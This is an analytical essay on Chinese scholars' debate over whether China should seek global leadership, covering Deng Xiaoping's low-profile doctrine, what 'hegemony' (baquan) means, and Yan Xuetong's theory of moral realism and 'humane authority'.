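# Should China seek global leadership? The debate among Chinese scholars

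## Who takes part in the debate, and what exactly is disputed?

Since about 2008, Chinese scholars of international relations have argued in public over whether their country should lead the world. Some think it should, and should start preparing now. Others want China to lead only in its own region, to turn its attention west towards Central Asia and the Middle East, or to hold back and deal with problems at home. The debate began among academics who doubted that Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile still suited a country as large and rich as China had become. It has grown more practical since the United States under Donald Trump began leaving international organisations and treaties, because each departure leaves work and influence that another country could take over.

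The Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") governs China and sets its foreign policy. Scholars advise the Party, explain its policies and sometimes object to them, within limits that censors enforce. *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order*, a paper from the Berlin institute MERICS, reports that an office under Party control administers the funding for all social science research, but also that scholars sometimes help to formulate official ideas.

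### The people and their institutions

Much of the writing comes from professors at Peking, Tsinghua and Renmin universities in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai. Many of them also publish in English, which is probably one reason foreigners know their views better than those of people closer to power.

State think tanks are closer to the officials they serve. Leonard (2026), in *A New World Disorder?*, ranks the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) as the country's top foreign-policy think tank and notes its close links to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. CICIR's analysts recently concluded that the liberal international order "has already collapsed", according to China Leadership Monitor, an American journal. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is larger and more academic, with institutes for most of the social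 sciences and for particular world regions.

Retired officials make up a smaller group. A former ambassador or general can write things in a newspaper that a serving one cannot, but readers don't know how many of their old colleagues agree. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, took a post at Tsinghua after leaving government. People also move between think tanks and universities, so an affiliation is only a rough guide to how close someone is to the state.

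Seven scholars come up again and again:

- Yan Xuetong was dean of Tsinghua's institute of international relations when Kanin, in *Hegemony As Euphemism*, reviewed his 2019 book on leadership. He calls his theory moral realism: the quality of a country's political leadership decides whether it rises and whether others follow it.
- Wang Jisi, founding president of the Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University, has long urged China to expand where the United States is paying little attention and to avoid confronting it directly.
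- Shi Yinhong of Renmin University warns that China is taking on more abroad than it can sustain.
- Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, studies American policy towards China and worked for years at CICIR.
- Wu Xinbo heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan and writes on relations with the United States and on order in the Asia-Pacific.
- Jin Canrong, also at Renmin, is a popular commentator with a large online audience and a confident view of China's prospects against the United States.
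- Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, spent much of his career in Singapore and connects China's standing abroad to reform at home.

Chinese scholars do not divide neatly into camps. In *China Debates Its Global Role*, Breslin and Ren brought together surveys in which Chinese specialists reviewed their colleagues' work. Some ideas were more prominent than others, but no single conception of what China thinks and wants emerged.

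### What "hegemony" means in Chinese

In English, hegemony can be a neutral or even approving word. Nordin's *Hegemony in Chinese?* (2014) traces it to a Latin term for predominance or leadership. One school of theorists has argued that a hegemon benefits the world by supplying public goods, such as security or open markets, which the leading state pays for and others share. A writer in China-US Focus points out that the word therefore causes confusion. When American generals and politicians condemn China's quest for hegemony, listeners cannot tell whether they object to a Chinese empire or to Chinese leadership of any kind.

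The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, is pejorative. Its root, *ba*, also appears in words for seizing something by force, aggressiveness and despotic conduct. To call a country a hegemon in Chinese is to accuse it of dominating others by force or of holding them to rules that it breaks itself. Classical writers contrasted the *ba* with the *wang*, the true king, who ruled by virtue and whom others followed voluntarily. Yan Xuetong draws his ideal of leadership from this contrast.

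In Chinese usage, whether a large state is leading or practising *baquan* depends on how it treats other states, not on its wealth or the size of its navy. A state is leading when it builds ports for its neighbours, opens its market to them and proposes a fisheries treaty, which they sign because they like the terms. If the same state then blocks a neighbour's exports to punish an unwelcome vote at the United Nations, or sends its own boats into waters that the treaty closes to everyone else, it is practising *baquan*.

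This usage explains a promise that Chinese leaders have repeated for more than fifty years. In December 1972, according to Beijing Review (2025), Mao Zedong adapted advice given to the first Ming emperor and told the country to dig tunnels, store grain and never seek hegemony. Deng Xiaoping attacked the "hegemonism" of the United States and the Soviet Union at the United Nations in 1974. Fareed, a student writing in Small Wars Journal's *Hegemony and the Chinese Grand Strategy* (2026), argues that the Party's meaning has stayed the same since then, and that it calls a state hegemonic for the kind of power the state uses, regardless of the amount. Foreign minister Wang Yi gave the current version of the promise in March 2026, when he told reporters that China will never seek hegemony or expansion, however strong it becomes, and called multipolarity the proper state of the world (China's Ministry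 of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi*, 2026).

Read literally, the promise rules out a way of behaving, but it does not commit China to staying in second place, letting others write international rules, or turning down followers. Both Yan Xuetong, who urges China to win followers, and Shi Yinhong, who urges restraint, can therefore endorse it.

It is also hard to check, because Chinese officials decide for themselves what counts as *baquan*. Nordin observes that they tend to apply the word to foreigners who criticise China or get in its way. A neighbour in a maritime dispute with China may see China as the bully.

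### How officials talk about leading

Officials have been much less definite about leadership than about hegemony. Early in 2017, as Trump first took office, three of them took different approaches to the subject. *China Says It Will Lead the World Economy* (Lui, 2017) reports that Zhang Jun, then head of international economic affairs at the foreign ministry, told foreign reporters that China was ready to lead the world economy if others retreated from globalisation. In February Xi Jinping told a national security meeting that China should "guide the international community" towards a more just order, a phrase Carla Freeman picked out in a ChinaFile exchange with Zha Daojiong and others. In March a reporter asked Wang Yi whether China wanted to displace the United States. He answered, "Rather than talking about leadership, we should really be talking about responsibility," and added that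 China did not believe some countries should lead others (Xinhua, *China to shoulder more responsibility rather than seeking leadership*, 2017).

That last remark rejects leadership itself, which goes well beyond the promise about hegemony. Officials have not held to it consistently, and Ma, in Asia Times (2026), traces a small shift. Officials still prefer softer verbs such as "guiding" (*yinling*) or "contributing", and when they do say "leadership" they usually mean that of a collective body such as the G20. In December 2025, however, Wang Yi said that China's capacity to lead new endeavours had grown. Ma argues that officials are cautious because a leader has to pay for public goods and a Chinese bid to lead would intensify the rivalry with Washington.

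A month before Wang's remark, researchers at the think tank of Xinhua, the state news agency, tried to remove the difficulty by redefining the term. Their report, *Jointly Building a New Model of Global Leadership* (2025), describes global leadership as a joint effort by countries and international organisations on an equal footing, and explicitly not as the hegemony of one big power, but it still gives major countries a "leading role". The government's white paper of June 2026, the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), refers more plainly to China's "participation in and leadership of global governance". It also describes China as "firmly leading" on climate.

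The English wording is weak evidence, since "leadership" may well translate the softer *yinling*. The drafters also applied the word more readily to fields of work, such as climate and biodiversity, than to other states, though they did credit China with having "led the Global South" (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). Even so, the tone differs from Wang's in 2017.

Xi's four global initiatives give the clearest official picture of what China would lead others towards. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) sets out the purpose of each:

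- The Global Development Initiative (2021) promotes international cooperation on development.
- The Global Security Initiative (2022) encourages states to settle their disputes through dialogue and consultation.
- The Global Civilization Initiative (2023) promotes exchange and mutual learning among civilisations.
- The Global Governance Initiative (2025) concerns the reform of international institutions, including a larger say for developing countries.

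The ministry denies wanting to overturn the existing order or build another one outside it. CGTN (2026) reports that Chinese planners have since written all four initiatives into the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The government counts nearly 160 countries and international organisations as supporters of the governance initiative alone. That figure is weak evidence of how many would follow China if doing so hurt their own interests. Wang Jisi told Leonard that Beijing puts forward principles it believes no country will oppose, and keeps them abstract for that reason.

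### Should, can, where and how

Much of the apparent disagreement among scholars comes from people answering different questions. Whether China *should* lead is a question about interests and values, including whether the influence would be worth the money and the enemies, and whether the world would be better for it. Whether it *can* lead depends on its resources and on whether anyone would follow. Two further questions are *where* it would lead, in Asia or across the world, and by what *means*, which might be aid, trade, alliances, force or good example. These questions are separate, so a scholar may think Chinese leadership desirable but still thirty years off.

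Whether China has the capacity to lead is the easiest question to study, because scholars have published forecasts. *China rises in an unstable world* (von Sydow 2026) examines about 60 Chinese scholarly and think-tank texts published since 2022. The writers expect China's influence to grow, but even the forecasts that run to mid-century do not describe a completed transfer of power from the West to China. Tang Shiping of Fudan expected no drastic change in the distribution of power in the decade to 2032. The Peking University economist Xia Qingjie was bolder, predicting that by 2040 China would have the largest economy, military parity with the United States and a central place in an international system that it leads. These forecasts do not show that China should seek leadership, because the burdens could be too great even if Xia is right.

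The vocabulary of the debate makes its geographic scope unclear. Zha, a Chinese scholar, asked how far *tianxia*, the classical "all under heaven", is supposed to reach, and remarked that expressions of grand strategy are vague by nature. In the same exchange, Chen Dingding denied that China aims at dominance even in Asia, but allowed that it might become dominant there as it grows rich and strong, and wondered whether to call this a "collateral benefit". Daniel Tobin, an American analyst, concluded from the Party's authoritative documents that Beijing wants far more than to be a regional power. Chen was talking about what China intends and Tobin partly about what its success would bring, so they disagree less than it seems, but they still have a real disagreement about China's intentions.

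People who agree on nearly everything else disagree about the means China should use. About a decade ago, Leonard writes, Beijing had a lively debate over whether to give up non-alignment and seek formal allies. China's only ally was North Korea, so it could not hope to win a contest of alliances against the United States. The government instead offered to protect other countries from having to choose a side. Leonard also reports that Chinese thinkers do not want their country to replace the United States as the world's policeman. That rules out one expensive form of leadership, but a state can decline to police the world and still set global trade rules or technical standards.

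Shi Yinhong is also easy to place in the wrong camp. ECFR's *Grand Designs* summarises articles of his from the time of Trump's first election, in which he urged China to slow down, define its interests more narrowly and build up its own strength first. He also thought disorder in the West could be a strategic opportunity for China, and feared that China would be unable to use the opportunity if it hurried too much.

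## Why did scholars begin to question Deng's advice to keep a low profile?

Shi Yinhong's call for China to slow down and build its strength first restated Deng Xiaoping's advice, which had guided Chinese diplomats since about 1990. Deng gave it after the army had crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 and Western governments had imposed sanctions, while communist rule was collapsing across Eastern Europe. Wang (2011), in *China's Search for a Grand Strategy*, writes that the crackdown and sanctions reminded China's leaders how easily trouble at home could combine with trouble abroad.

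### What Deng advised

In December 2011, Qu Xing, then head of the China Institute of International Studies, credited Deng with seven four-character phrases: observe calmly, hold our position, respond coolly, be good at seeming unskilled, never take the lead, keep a low profile, and get something done. He was speaking at a debate held by Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, which printed it under the title *Experts: The International Landscape, Rethinking the Low Profile*. Over time, the list shrank to its last two phrases. Scholars have studied "keep a low profile" at length but hardly discussed "get something done", according to *Striving for achievement in a new era* (2020).

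In a talk to Party leaders on 24 December 1990, published as *Seize the Opportunity To Develop the Economy*, Deng said that some developing countries wanted China to lead the Third World, but that China had to refuse. He said it lacked the resources and strength for the role, and would gain nothing from it and lose most of its initiative. But he added that China could not "simply do nothing", and should help to promote a new international political and economic order.

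Whether Deng's advice still applies to a strong China depends on whether it was a tactic for a weak country or a lasting principle. His talk supports both readings. Poverty and weakness were temporary reasons for refusing to lead, but a rich state that leads a bloc can still lose its freedom of action by getting drawn into the bloc's quarrels. Deng also called the refusal a basic state policy, which suggests that he expected it to last.

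The Global Times panel disagreed over whether the low profile was a strategy or a tactic, but the label a speaker chose was a poor guide to whether he wanted to keep it. Luo Yuan, a major general, called it a tactic that becomes a strategy only when China combines it with getting something done. Li Shenming, a vice-president of CASS, also called it tactical, but wanted China to keep to it for the long term, except when China had to oppose hegemony or defend its territory. Qu considered it a complete strategy of playing down ideology, concentrating on the economy, and working for a fairer world order. He believed China needed it more in 2011 than in the early 1990s, because success had made ideological enthusiasm more tempting.

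Foreigners often know the phrase as "hide our capacities and bide our time", which sounds like a plan to deceive them. Zhu (2010), a Shanghai professor, complained in *Reflections on the Diplomatic Strategy of Keeping a Low Profile and Getting Something Done* that Western powers had distorted it. He partly blamed China for not researching or explaining the policy openly enough. But Cui Liru, then president of CICIR, said at the Global Times debate that a slogan needing so much complicated explanation was already in trouble.

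### What changed in 2008

Some scholars had doubts before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Ye, a professor at Peking University, marked the centenary of Deng's birth with *Inheriting, Developing and Rethinking Deng Xiaoping's Diplomatic Thought in New Circumstances* (2004). He wanted China to keep most of Deng's ideas but reach new conclusions where the conditions behind them had changed greatly.

In 2008 those conditions visibly changed. Beijing hosted the Olympics in August, and within weeks a financial crisis spread from the United States through the Western economies. The crisis hurt Chinese exports too, but China recovered quickly and by 2010 had the world's second-largest economy. It became harder to claim, as Deng had, that "we aren't strong enough." Wang Jisi wrote that China's power relative to other great states had grown more than even its own leaders expected. Foreign governments also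 saw this growth and asked China to contribute more to dealing with international problems.

Official language began to change before Xi took office. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy* reports that, after a 2009 conference of China's ambassadors, some commentators saw President Hu Jintao's more active approach to soft power as a departure from Deng's guideline. That November, an official magazine set out Hu's views on the times, which included "shared responsibilities" and "enthusiastic participation" in global affairs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Hu Jintao Unveils Major Foreign-Policy Initiative*.

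In 2010 China reacted strongly to American arms sales to Taiwan, to American and South Korean exercises in the Yellow Sea, and to Japan's detention of a Chinese sailor. Wang called this behaviour increasingly assertive. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston was less sure that much had changed. According to Qin's *Continuity through Change* (2014), Johnston found that American and English-language writers described China as "assertive" at least ten times as often after 2008, but underestimated how assertive some of its earlier policies had been.

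### Yan Xuetong's two camps

In *How Assertive Should a Great Power Be*, written for foreign readers in March 2011, Yan Xuetong (2011) dated the debate to the Olympics and divided Chinese analysts into two camps. He belonged to what he called the minority, which wanted China to take on more responsibility abroad. He argued that a country hoping to regain its standing as a great power had to behave like one, and that China should act as a humane authority, a leader whom others accept because they trust it. The mainstream suspected that Western countries were asking China to do more in order to exhaust its resources. Yan saw the same attitude in China's frequent abstentions at the UN Security Council.

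Yan's best evidence that policy was shifting was China's response to events in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government was attacking protesters. On 26 February China voted for UN sanctions against the government. It also sent a warship and four military aircraft to help evacuate Chinese citizens, and by 5 March it had brought out 35,860 of them along with 2,100 foreigners. Yan called this response a clear break with keeping a low profile.

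Sending the military to rescue Chinese citizens from Libya was a smaller break with the low profile than Yan suggested. Most governments rescue their own citizens if they can, and Yan conceded that even supporters of the low profile did not object to using the military for this. When the Security Council voted on using force against Gaddafi, China abstained as usual. The sanctions vote is better evidence of a change, because China took a position on how another government treated its own people. Yan wrote that a few years earlier almost no Chinese scholar had challenged the principle of non-intervention. By 2011, scholars were debating sanctions on North Korea and how Beijing should have responded to attacks on ethnic Chinese in Myanmar in 2009.

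Yan was also summarising his opponents, who had better arguments than fear of a Western plot. At the Global Times debate, Qu and Li defended the low profile without relying on that fear. Zhou Hong, who directed European studies at CASS, took neither side. She said it had been wrong twenty years earlier to talk only of a low profile, and it would now be wrong to talk only of getting something done.

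### Xu Jin's six myths

Xu Jin, also of CASS, attacked more of the old consensus at once. The Diplomat's *Chinese Foreign Policy Needs Major Reform* lists six "myths" that he wanted China to discard:

- China should keep a low profile.
- It should not seek alliances.
- It should not seek leadership.
- It will not become a superpower.
- Its relationship with the United States is the most important one.
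- Its foreign policy should serve economic development.

In a joint paper, Xu Jin and Du Zheyuan used the milder term "thinking sets" and acknowledged that these ideas had helped analysts for many years. Other scholars were already arguing about all six ideas.

Cui thought the low profile was hard to reconcile with the official goal of national rejuvenation and left China poorly prepared for growing rivalry among the great powers. Yan (2014), in *From Keeping a Low Profile to Striving for Achievement*, found that China's foreign relations had improved over the previous two years under a more assertive policy, which critics had expected to fail. However, two years is a short time to judge by, and Yan had been urging such a policy since at least 2011. Qu defended the low profile, arguing that it had never stopped China from stating its views or from fighting back if attacked.

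Scholars disagreed about whether diplomacy should put economic growth or political aims first. In Qin's summary, Yan wanted political aims to come first, so that even closer economic ties would serve a political purpose. Qin replied that the Party's 2012 congress had again made economic development the central task. Foreign minister Wang Yi still described China as ranking about 80th in income per head, with more than 100 million people below the poverty line. Whether growth should come first also depends on how dangerous the world is. In a televised debate, Luo Yuan argued that China's security was deteriorating and that it should prepare for war, while Wu Jianmin, a former ambassador, saw no war coming and wanted China to keep focusing on development.

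Yan reasoned that China needed allies to compete with Washington for leadership. Qin thought this was impossible because no major power, including Russia, would offer China an alliance or accept one. He did not consider even North Korea an ally, although Leonard calls it China's only one. Qin's objection would be much weaker if a willing partner appeared.

Some critics of the priority given to Washington did not share Yan's ambitions. In *How Sino-centrism and U.S.-centrism warp(ed?) Beijing's foreign policy thinking* (2008), Tang Shiping and Qi Dapeng warned equally against seeing the world only in relation to the United States and seeing it through China's imagined glory. They wanted China to be a normal nation-state. A reader could therefore accept Xu's fifth point and still reject his third. Qin defended the priority on practical grounds, arguing that the United States could do more than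 any other country to help or hinder China's rejuvenation, and that mistrust made steady relations more necessary.

Scholars measured China's strength in different ways. Those who wanted a new strategy looked at total output, which in their view already made China one of two poles in the world. Li looked at income per head, by which he ranked China below 100th, and still placed it in the Third World. Both measures are sound, but total output is a better guide to how many ships and loans a government can pay for, and income per head to what its citizens still lack. Qin argued instead that foreign policy existed to serve needs at home, so a struggle for world leadership could not be a realistic goal.

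Xu expected new ideas to replace all six within ten years, and he was partly right. Officials now speak of leading in some fields, for example in the June 2026 white paper, but China has not built the alliances that Yan wanted.

### Did China have a strategy to replace?

Yan and Xu wrote as if China had a strategy it could replace with a better one. In 2011, Wang Jisi doubted that it had one. He wrote that a grand strategy has to identify a country's core interests, the outside forces that threaten them, and what its leaders can do to protect them. China's policies had been consistent for three decades, but the government had never published a document setting out its goals and how to reach them.

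Wang thought the difficulty lay in China's core interests. Dai Bingguo, the state councillor responsible for foreign affairs, had defined them in December 2010 as the stability of the Party's rule and the socialist system, sovereignty and territorial unity, and sustainable development. These can conflict. If China sends ships to enforce a claim to a reef, it may strengthen its sovereignty but lose trade with a neighbour that also claims the reef, and push that neighbour towards the United States. ECFR quotes Wang as saying that without a ranking, it is "almost impossible to devise a straightforward organizing principle". He added that China's political elites held too many different views to agree easily.

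Wang did see the beginnings of a strategy in four changes: a broader idea of security that included terrorism and piracy, more diplomacy through international bodies, more attention to the social effects of growth, and more concern for China's image. A year later he proposed a direction in his March West article. His doubts about an overall strategy lasted longer. As late as 2015, Shi Yinhong thought China was only "beginning to come up with a grand strategy".

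Wang Yizhou, a colleague of Wang Jisi's at Peking University, tried to answer the practical question without waiting for a grand strategy. In a 2011 book on what he called "creative involvement", he argued that China should help to solve crises abroad through mediation, aid, peacekeeping and its own proposals, but should not impose solutions by force or overthrow governments. The naval patrols against pirates off Somalia, which China joined at the end of 2008, fit this description, but Somalia's government had agreed to foreign help and the UN had authorised it. Creative involvement gives less guidance when the government is itself the danger, as in Libya, and outsiders must either act against its wishes or stand aside.

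### What Xi changed in 2013

In October 2013 Xi Jinping used the phrase "striving for achievement" at a Party conference on relations with neighbouring countries. Yan and Xu took it as the sign of a new foreign policy. In 2017 Yan wrote that Chinese diplomacy had moved between 2012 and 2014 from keeping a low profile to striving for achievement. In 2011, however, he had thought that Libya already marked the break, which suggests that Xi named a change that had begun under Hu.

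Qin, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, argued that Xi had extended Deng's advice. In his view, Yan's contrast between the two policies followed a Western habit of treating opposites as being in conflict, whereas the Chinese tradition is to look for a middle course that combines them. This cultural argument is weak, since Yan is also Chinese and has drawn heavily on classical Chinese thought.

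Qin studied official speeches and found that the Party still made development at home its main goal, rejected alliances and put relations with major powers first. The clear change was a firmer defence of core interests, which Xi said no country should expect China to trade away. Qin concluded that China would take a harder line when its core interests were at stake and otherwise keep a low profile.

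Many Chinese specialists, perhaps most, shared his view that there had been no fundamental change. But speeches are imperfect evidence for this view, because Party leaders tend to repeat their predecessors' formulas even when they are changing course. Qin's rule also lets the Party decide what counts as a core interest. If the Party adds more disputes to the list, Deng's advice will apply to fewer issues without any leader having to renounce it.

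China's next moves fit Yan's account better on leadership and Qin's better on alliances. In autumn 2013 Xi proposed the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of Chinese-financed infrastructure abroad, and China later founded a development bank with dozens of member countries. Chen Gang, an analyst in Singapore cited by ECFR, judged that the Belt and Road had altered the principle of keeping a low profile. Yan did not conclude that China should push harder everywhere, and he titled his 2017 article *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*.

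## What is humane authority, and why does Yan Xuetong want China to seek it?

Yan Xuetong bases his case for Chinese leadership on moral realism, his theory of how great powers replace one another. He began working towards it in 2005, when he started studying what Chinese thinkers had written about relations between states before the Qin dynasty unified the country in 221 BC. *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (Yan, 2019) sets out the theory at book length in English.

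Yan agrees with realists in international relations that states look after their own interests in a world with no government above them. But he argues that a powerful state gains more, and keeps its gains longer, if it honours its promises and follows rules that other states accept. He wants China to become a humane authority, which requires it to earn trust and apply the same rules to its friends and its rivals.

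### How a weaker state overtakes a stronger one

In an earlier paper, Yan asked why a rising state can displace a leading one that has a stronger economy and army, better technology and schools, and a better political system. Paul Kennedy attributed the decline of leading states to commitments they no longer had the means to defend, Robert Gilpin to the economic cost of staying on top, and Richard Ned Lebow to arrogance. Yan objects that these theories explain why the leader falls, but not why one particular challenger takes its place while others fail.

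China quickly narrowed its gap with the United States after 2000. Yan Xuetong attributes this to political leadership, by which he means the whole group of people who make decisions at the top. Some theorists instead credit a country's growth to elected government and the separation of powers, but their theory implies that China should have fallen behind. In Yan's view, a country whose leaders keep reforming what no longer works gains strength faster than its rivals. The leaders of a dominant state often see little need to change institutions they are proud of, so a challenger can catch up over several decades.

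Yan sorts national leaderships by whether they want to raise their country's standing and whether they admit and correct their mistakes. An "inactive" leadership does neither, and avoids conflict. A "conservative" one corrects its mistakes but is content with the country's position, and relies on trade. An "aggressive" one is ambitious but won't admit mistakes, and turns to force. A "proactive" one is ambitious, corrects its mistakes and looks for foreign support. Yan gives this type the best chance of success. He cites 2013 as evidence that leaders matter separately from resources. China was hardly stronger than in 2012, but its new leader stopped keeping a low profile because, in Yan's view, he believed in power rather than wealth, unlike his predecessors.

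In Yan's account, morality matters because it affects how other states react. He distinguishes power, which works by coercion, from authority, which works by trust. A police officer has power over drivers, who have to obey, while a doctor has authority over patients, who follow advice because they believe the doctor knows best. A state with authority gains power as others rally to it, but a state can also grow more powerful while losing authority. Yan thinks this happened to the United States after it invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN authorisation.

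Yan's moral standard is modest. He expects governments to serve their own people first, and he judges them by rules that nearly all states accept and can easily follow, such as repaying debts and standing by allies. He gives less weight to generosity because few states manage it. The most basic requirement is what he calls strategic credibility, a reputation for keeping promises, which he ranks alongside not lying. Other states can trust a country that gives little aid, as long as it doesn't deceive them.

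### The formula for national strength

Yan expresses the role of leadership in a formula for a state's total strength, or comprehensive capability (CC):

CC = (M + E + C) × P

M, E and C stand for military, economic and cultural resources. P is political capability, which depends mainly on whether the leaders are reforming in the right direction and how fully they carry out the reforms. Because P multiplies the other three, large resources give a state little power under bad leaders, and none if P falls to zero. Yan's example is the Soviet Union, which still had a much stronger army and economy than most countries when it dissolved in 1991.

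The invented figures below show how a state with fewer resources can come out ahead.

| | Military | Economic | Cultural | Total resources | Political capability | Comprehensive capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A (dominant) | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| State B (rising) | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |

State B leads with less than two-thirds of A's resources. If A's leaders raise their political capability to 0.6, A's total rises to 96 and it retakes the lead without adding any resources. Suppose, though, that 20 of A's 160 points belong to an ally that then changes sides. A's total falls to 140 × 0.6 = 84, while B's rises to 120 × 0.9 = 108, so B leads again. Yan attaches so much importance to credibility because an ally that changes sides strengthens one rival and weakens the other at the same time.

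The formula works better as a summary of Yan's argument than as a measuring tool. He gives no scale for political capability, and it is unclear how anyone would add military strength to cultural influence. The reasoning also risks being circular, because Yan defines reform as change for the better and judges leaders' capacity for it by the results. A historian who already knows that the Soviet Union collapsed can therefore always conclude that its political capability was close to zero. To test the theory properly, someone would have to score the leaders of several countries in advance and compare the scores with what happened later.

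Yan does at least make forecasts with dates. In the book, which he finished in May 2018, he predicted that between 2019 and 2028 China and the United States would become the world's two poles and avoid war with each other, that neither would provide global leadership, and that regional powers elsewhere would use force more often. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the wars in the Middle East fit the last prediction. But someone who had never seen the formula could have made the same predictions, so their success is weak evidence that leadership multiplies resources.

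### Four kinds of leading state

Yan classifies leadership abroad separately because making a country stronger does not make it a good leader of others. His classification depends on whether other states can trust the leader's promises, and whether the leader acts consistently on one principle or applies a double standard.

| Kind of leadership | Trustworthy? | Consistent? | Yan's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
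| Humane authority | Yes | Yes | The Western Zhou dynasty; the United States under Franklin Roosevelt |
| Hegemony | Yes, to its allies | No | The state of Qi in the seventh century BC; the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War |
| Anemocracy | No | No | King You of Zhou, in the eighth century BC |
| Tyranny | No | Yes | The Qin dynasty; Nazi Germany |

If a leading state's ally and its rival each seized an island from a weaker neighbour, a humane authority would press both to give the islands back. A hegemon would defend its ally and punish its rival. An anemocracy would give way to whichever was stronger and bully the other. A tyranny would break its promises to everyone and take both islands for itself if it could. Yan counts a tyranny as consistent because it relies on force in all its dealings, so consistency is a virtue only in a state that also keeps its word.

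Anemocracy, from the Greek for wind, is the least familiar of the terms. In Yan's example, King You lit the beacons that summoned his allies to war just to amuse his favourite concubine. When invaders did come and he lit the beacons again, his allies ignored them. Yan's earlier paper included only the other three kinds. By the time of the book, Trump was president, and Yan wrote that some American scholars saw Trump's administration as an anemocracy.

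The original three types came from Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC. Xunzi described a sage king who tries to win people over, a hegemon who tries to gain allies, and a third kind of ruler who wants land. He thought a ruler who established justice would become a king, one who established trust would become a hegemon, and one who relied on trickery would perish. Yan also draws on Mencius, who was harsher about hegemons and thought they only pretended to be benevolent, and on the *Guanzi*, a collection of writings that ranks several grades of ruler.

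Following Xunzi, Yan views hegemony more favorably than Chinese officials do when they use the term. In his theory, a hegemon applies double standards but keeps its commitments to its allies and maintains a fairly stable order. He ranks hegemony second best, well above the other two types of leadership, and gives the United States some credit for NATO.

Humane authority is rare in Yan's account, and it isn't exclusively Chinese. He chose Roosevelt as an example because American troops liberated countries that Germany and Japan had occupied, and because his government helped create the United Nations. The choice is generous, because Yan also requires a humane authority to practise the same values at home as abroad, and Roosevelt's government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens.

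A humane authority maintains order by setting an example of following the rules, rewarding states that follow them, and punishing states that break them. Yan puts most weight on example, because states that willingly copy a successful leader need less policing. The leader still has to be strong, because it must be able to punish. Yan accepts that a weak state has little effect on how others act, however well it behaves.

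### What Yan wants China to do

Yan's most controversial advice is that China should form military alliances. In the New York Times interview *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, Yan (2016) said that non-alignment, which China adopted in 1982, had been right for a weak country but no longer served the world's second-largest power. He counted Pakistan as China's only real ally and thought China should consider putting military bases in allied countries. He blamed the government's reluctance to form alliances on years of propaganda that had dismissed them as a relic of the Cold War.

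Yan argues that a leading state earns trust mainly by protecting others, above all its neighbours. States that trust it become its allies and contribute their own resources, which its rival can then no longer draw on. Trade and loans can't do this, in his view, because they don't change the nature of a relationship. He therefore wanted China to limit its economic assistance, including loans, to 1 percent of its foreign reserves, or about $35 billion for 2015, and to give friendly countries military aid instead. He also expected alliances to steady relations with the United States, which would find it harder to contain a China that had allies.

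Yan answers the common objection that a small ally could drag its protector into a war by citing the American political scientist Michael Beckley, who found that this risk had been real but manageable for the United States. Beckley also found that when the United States overreached, its own leaders were mostly to blame, not its allies. This evidence is useful, but the United States has an ocean on either side, while China has land borders with fourteen states. Several of them have quarrels with one another or with China, so an alliance with one could easily make an enemy of another.

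Alliances also fit awkwardly with Yan's ancient source, Xunzi, for whom the hegemon collects allies while the sage king wins people over more widely. Yan can answer that credibility comes first and humane authority builds on it, so China would become a trusted ally to some states before it treated all states by the same rules. But the United States and the Soviet Union both gained many allies and, by Yan's classification, never got beyond hegemony.

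Yan supports Chinese global leadership, but his second piece of advice is to concentrate on the neighbourhood first. ChinaFile's *Devising a New Formula for Global Leadership* (2018) summarises a podcast from the same year in which he said that China could not yet take America's place and should strengthen its position in its own region before moving too quickly into other parts of the world. In the book he went further, arguing that China can't achieve national rejuvenation unless it becomes the dominant power in East Asia. He expected the region to replace Europe as the centre of world politics because both superpowers have their largest interests there.

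The third part of the programme concerns China's own government. Yan takes from tradition the principle that a ruler should be a sage at home and a humane authority abroad, and he concludes that a state can't lead by example if it breaks its own principles in how it treats its citizens. In the 2016 interview he said that the essence of democracy should be the same in all countries, including China, and that it means leaders should accept correction through criticism from the people. He considered freedom of speech necessary, but thought an old Chinese institution was more important. Imperial courts had officials whose job was to tell the emperor he was wrong, and who were immune from punishment for it. Yan believed this was a more efficient way to correct strategic mistakes.

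The comparison shows that Yan wants criticism to improve a ruler's decisions. Remonstrating officials do this, which raises political capability in his formula, but they give the public no way to replace the ruler. A citizen who wants free speech for other reasons, such as to expose a corrupt local official or practise a religion, gets less from this arrangement.

Yan also has a set of values for China to promote. He forms each by joining a liberal value to a Confucian one:

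- Equality and benevolence together produce fairness. His illustration is boxing, where weight classes give small fighters a proper chance. Climate treaties that ask more of rich countries follow the same idea.
- Democracy and righteousness produce justice, which requires a good result as well as a legitimate procedure. The US Congress authorised the Iraq war, but Yan considers the war unjust because Iraq did not have the weapons that were supposed to justify it.
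- Freedom and *li*, the rites or customs that govern polite conduct, produce civility. He thinks customs can restrain insults that the law allows, and that similar norms could keep competition between China and the United States peaceful.

Smaller countries might well like the first of these. The second is riskier for them, because somebody has to decide which results are just. An anonymous reviewer in China Books Review's *Follow the leader* noted that it offers China a way around its principle of non-interference, because Yan does not count an action as interference if the UN has approved it and its purpose is righteous, as with the sanctions on apartheid South Africa. The reviewer also objected to Yan's claim that equality without allowance for differences amounts to the law of the jungle, since supporters of democracy see equal rights as protection for the weak.

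### Could China become a humane authority?

A humane authority differs from a hegemon only in treating its rivals by the same rules as its friends, so Yan's argument depends heavily on whether any state can do that. The American political scientist Larson (2020), in *Can China Change the International System?*, argued that double standards are hard to avoid because they come from an inherent psychological bias. Yan's book, published before her critique, partly answers it. He describes his four kinds of leadership as ideal types and says that most real leaderships mix two of them. If so, China could win followers simply by having fewer double standards than the United States.

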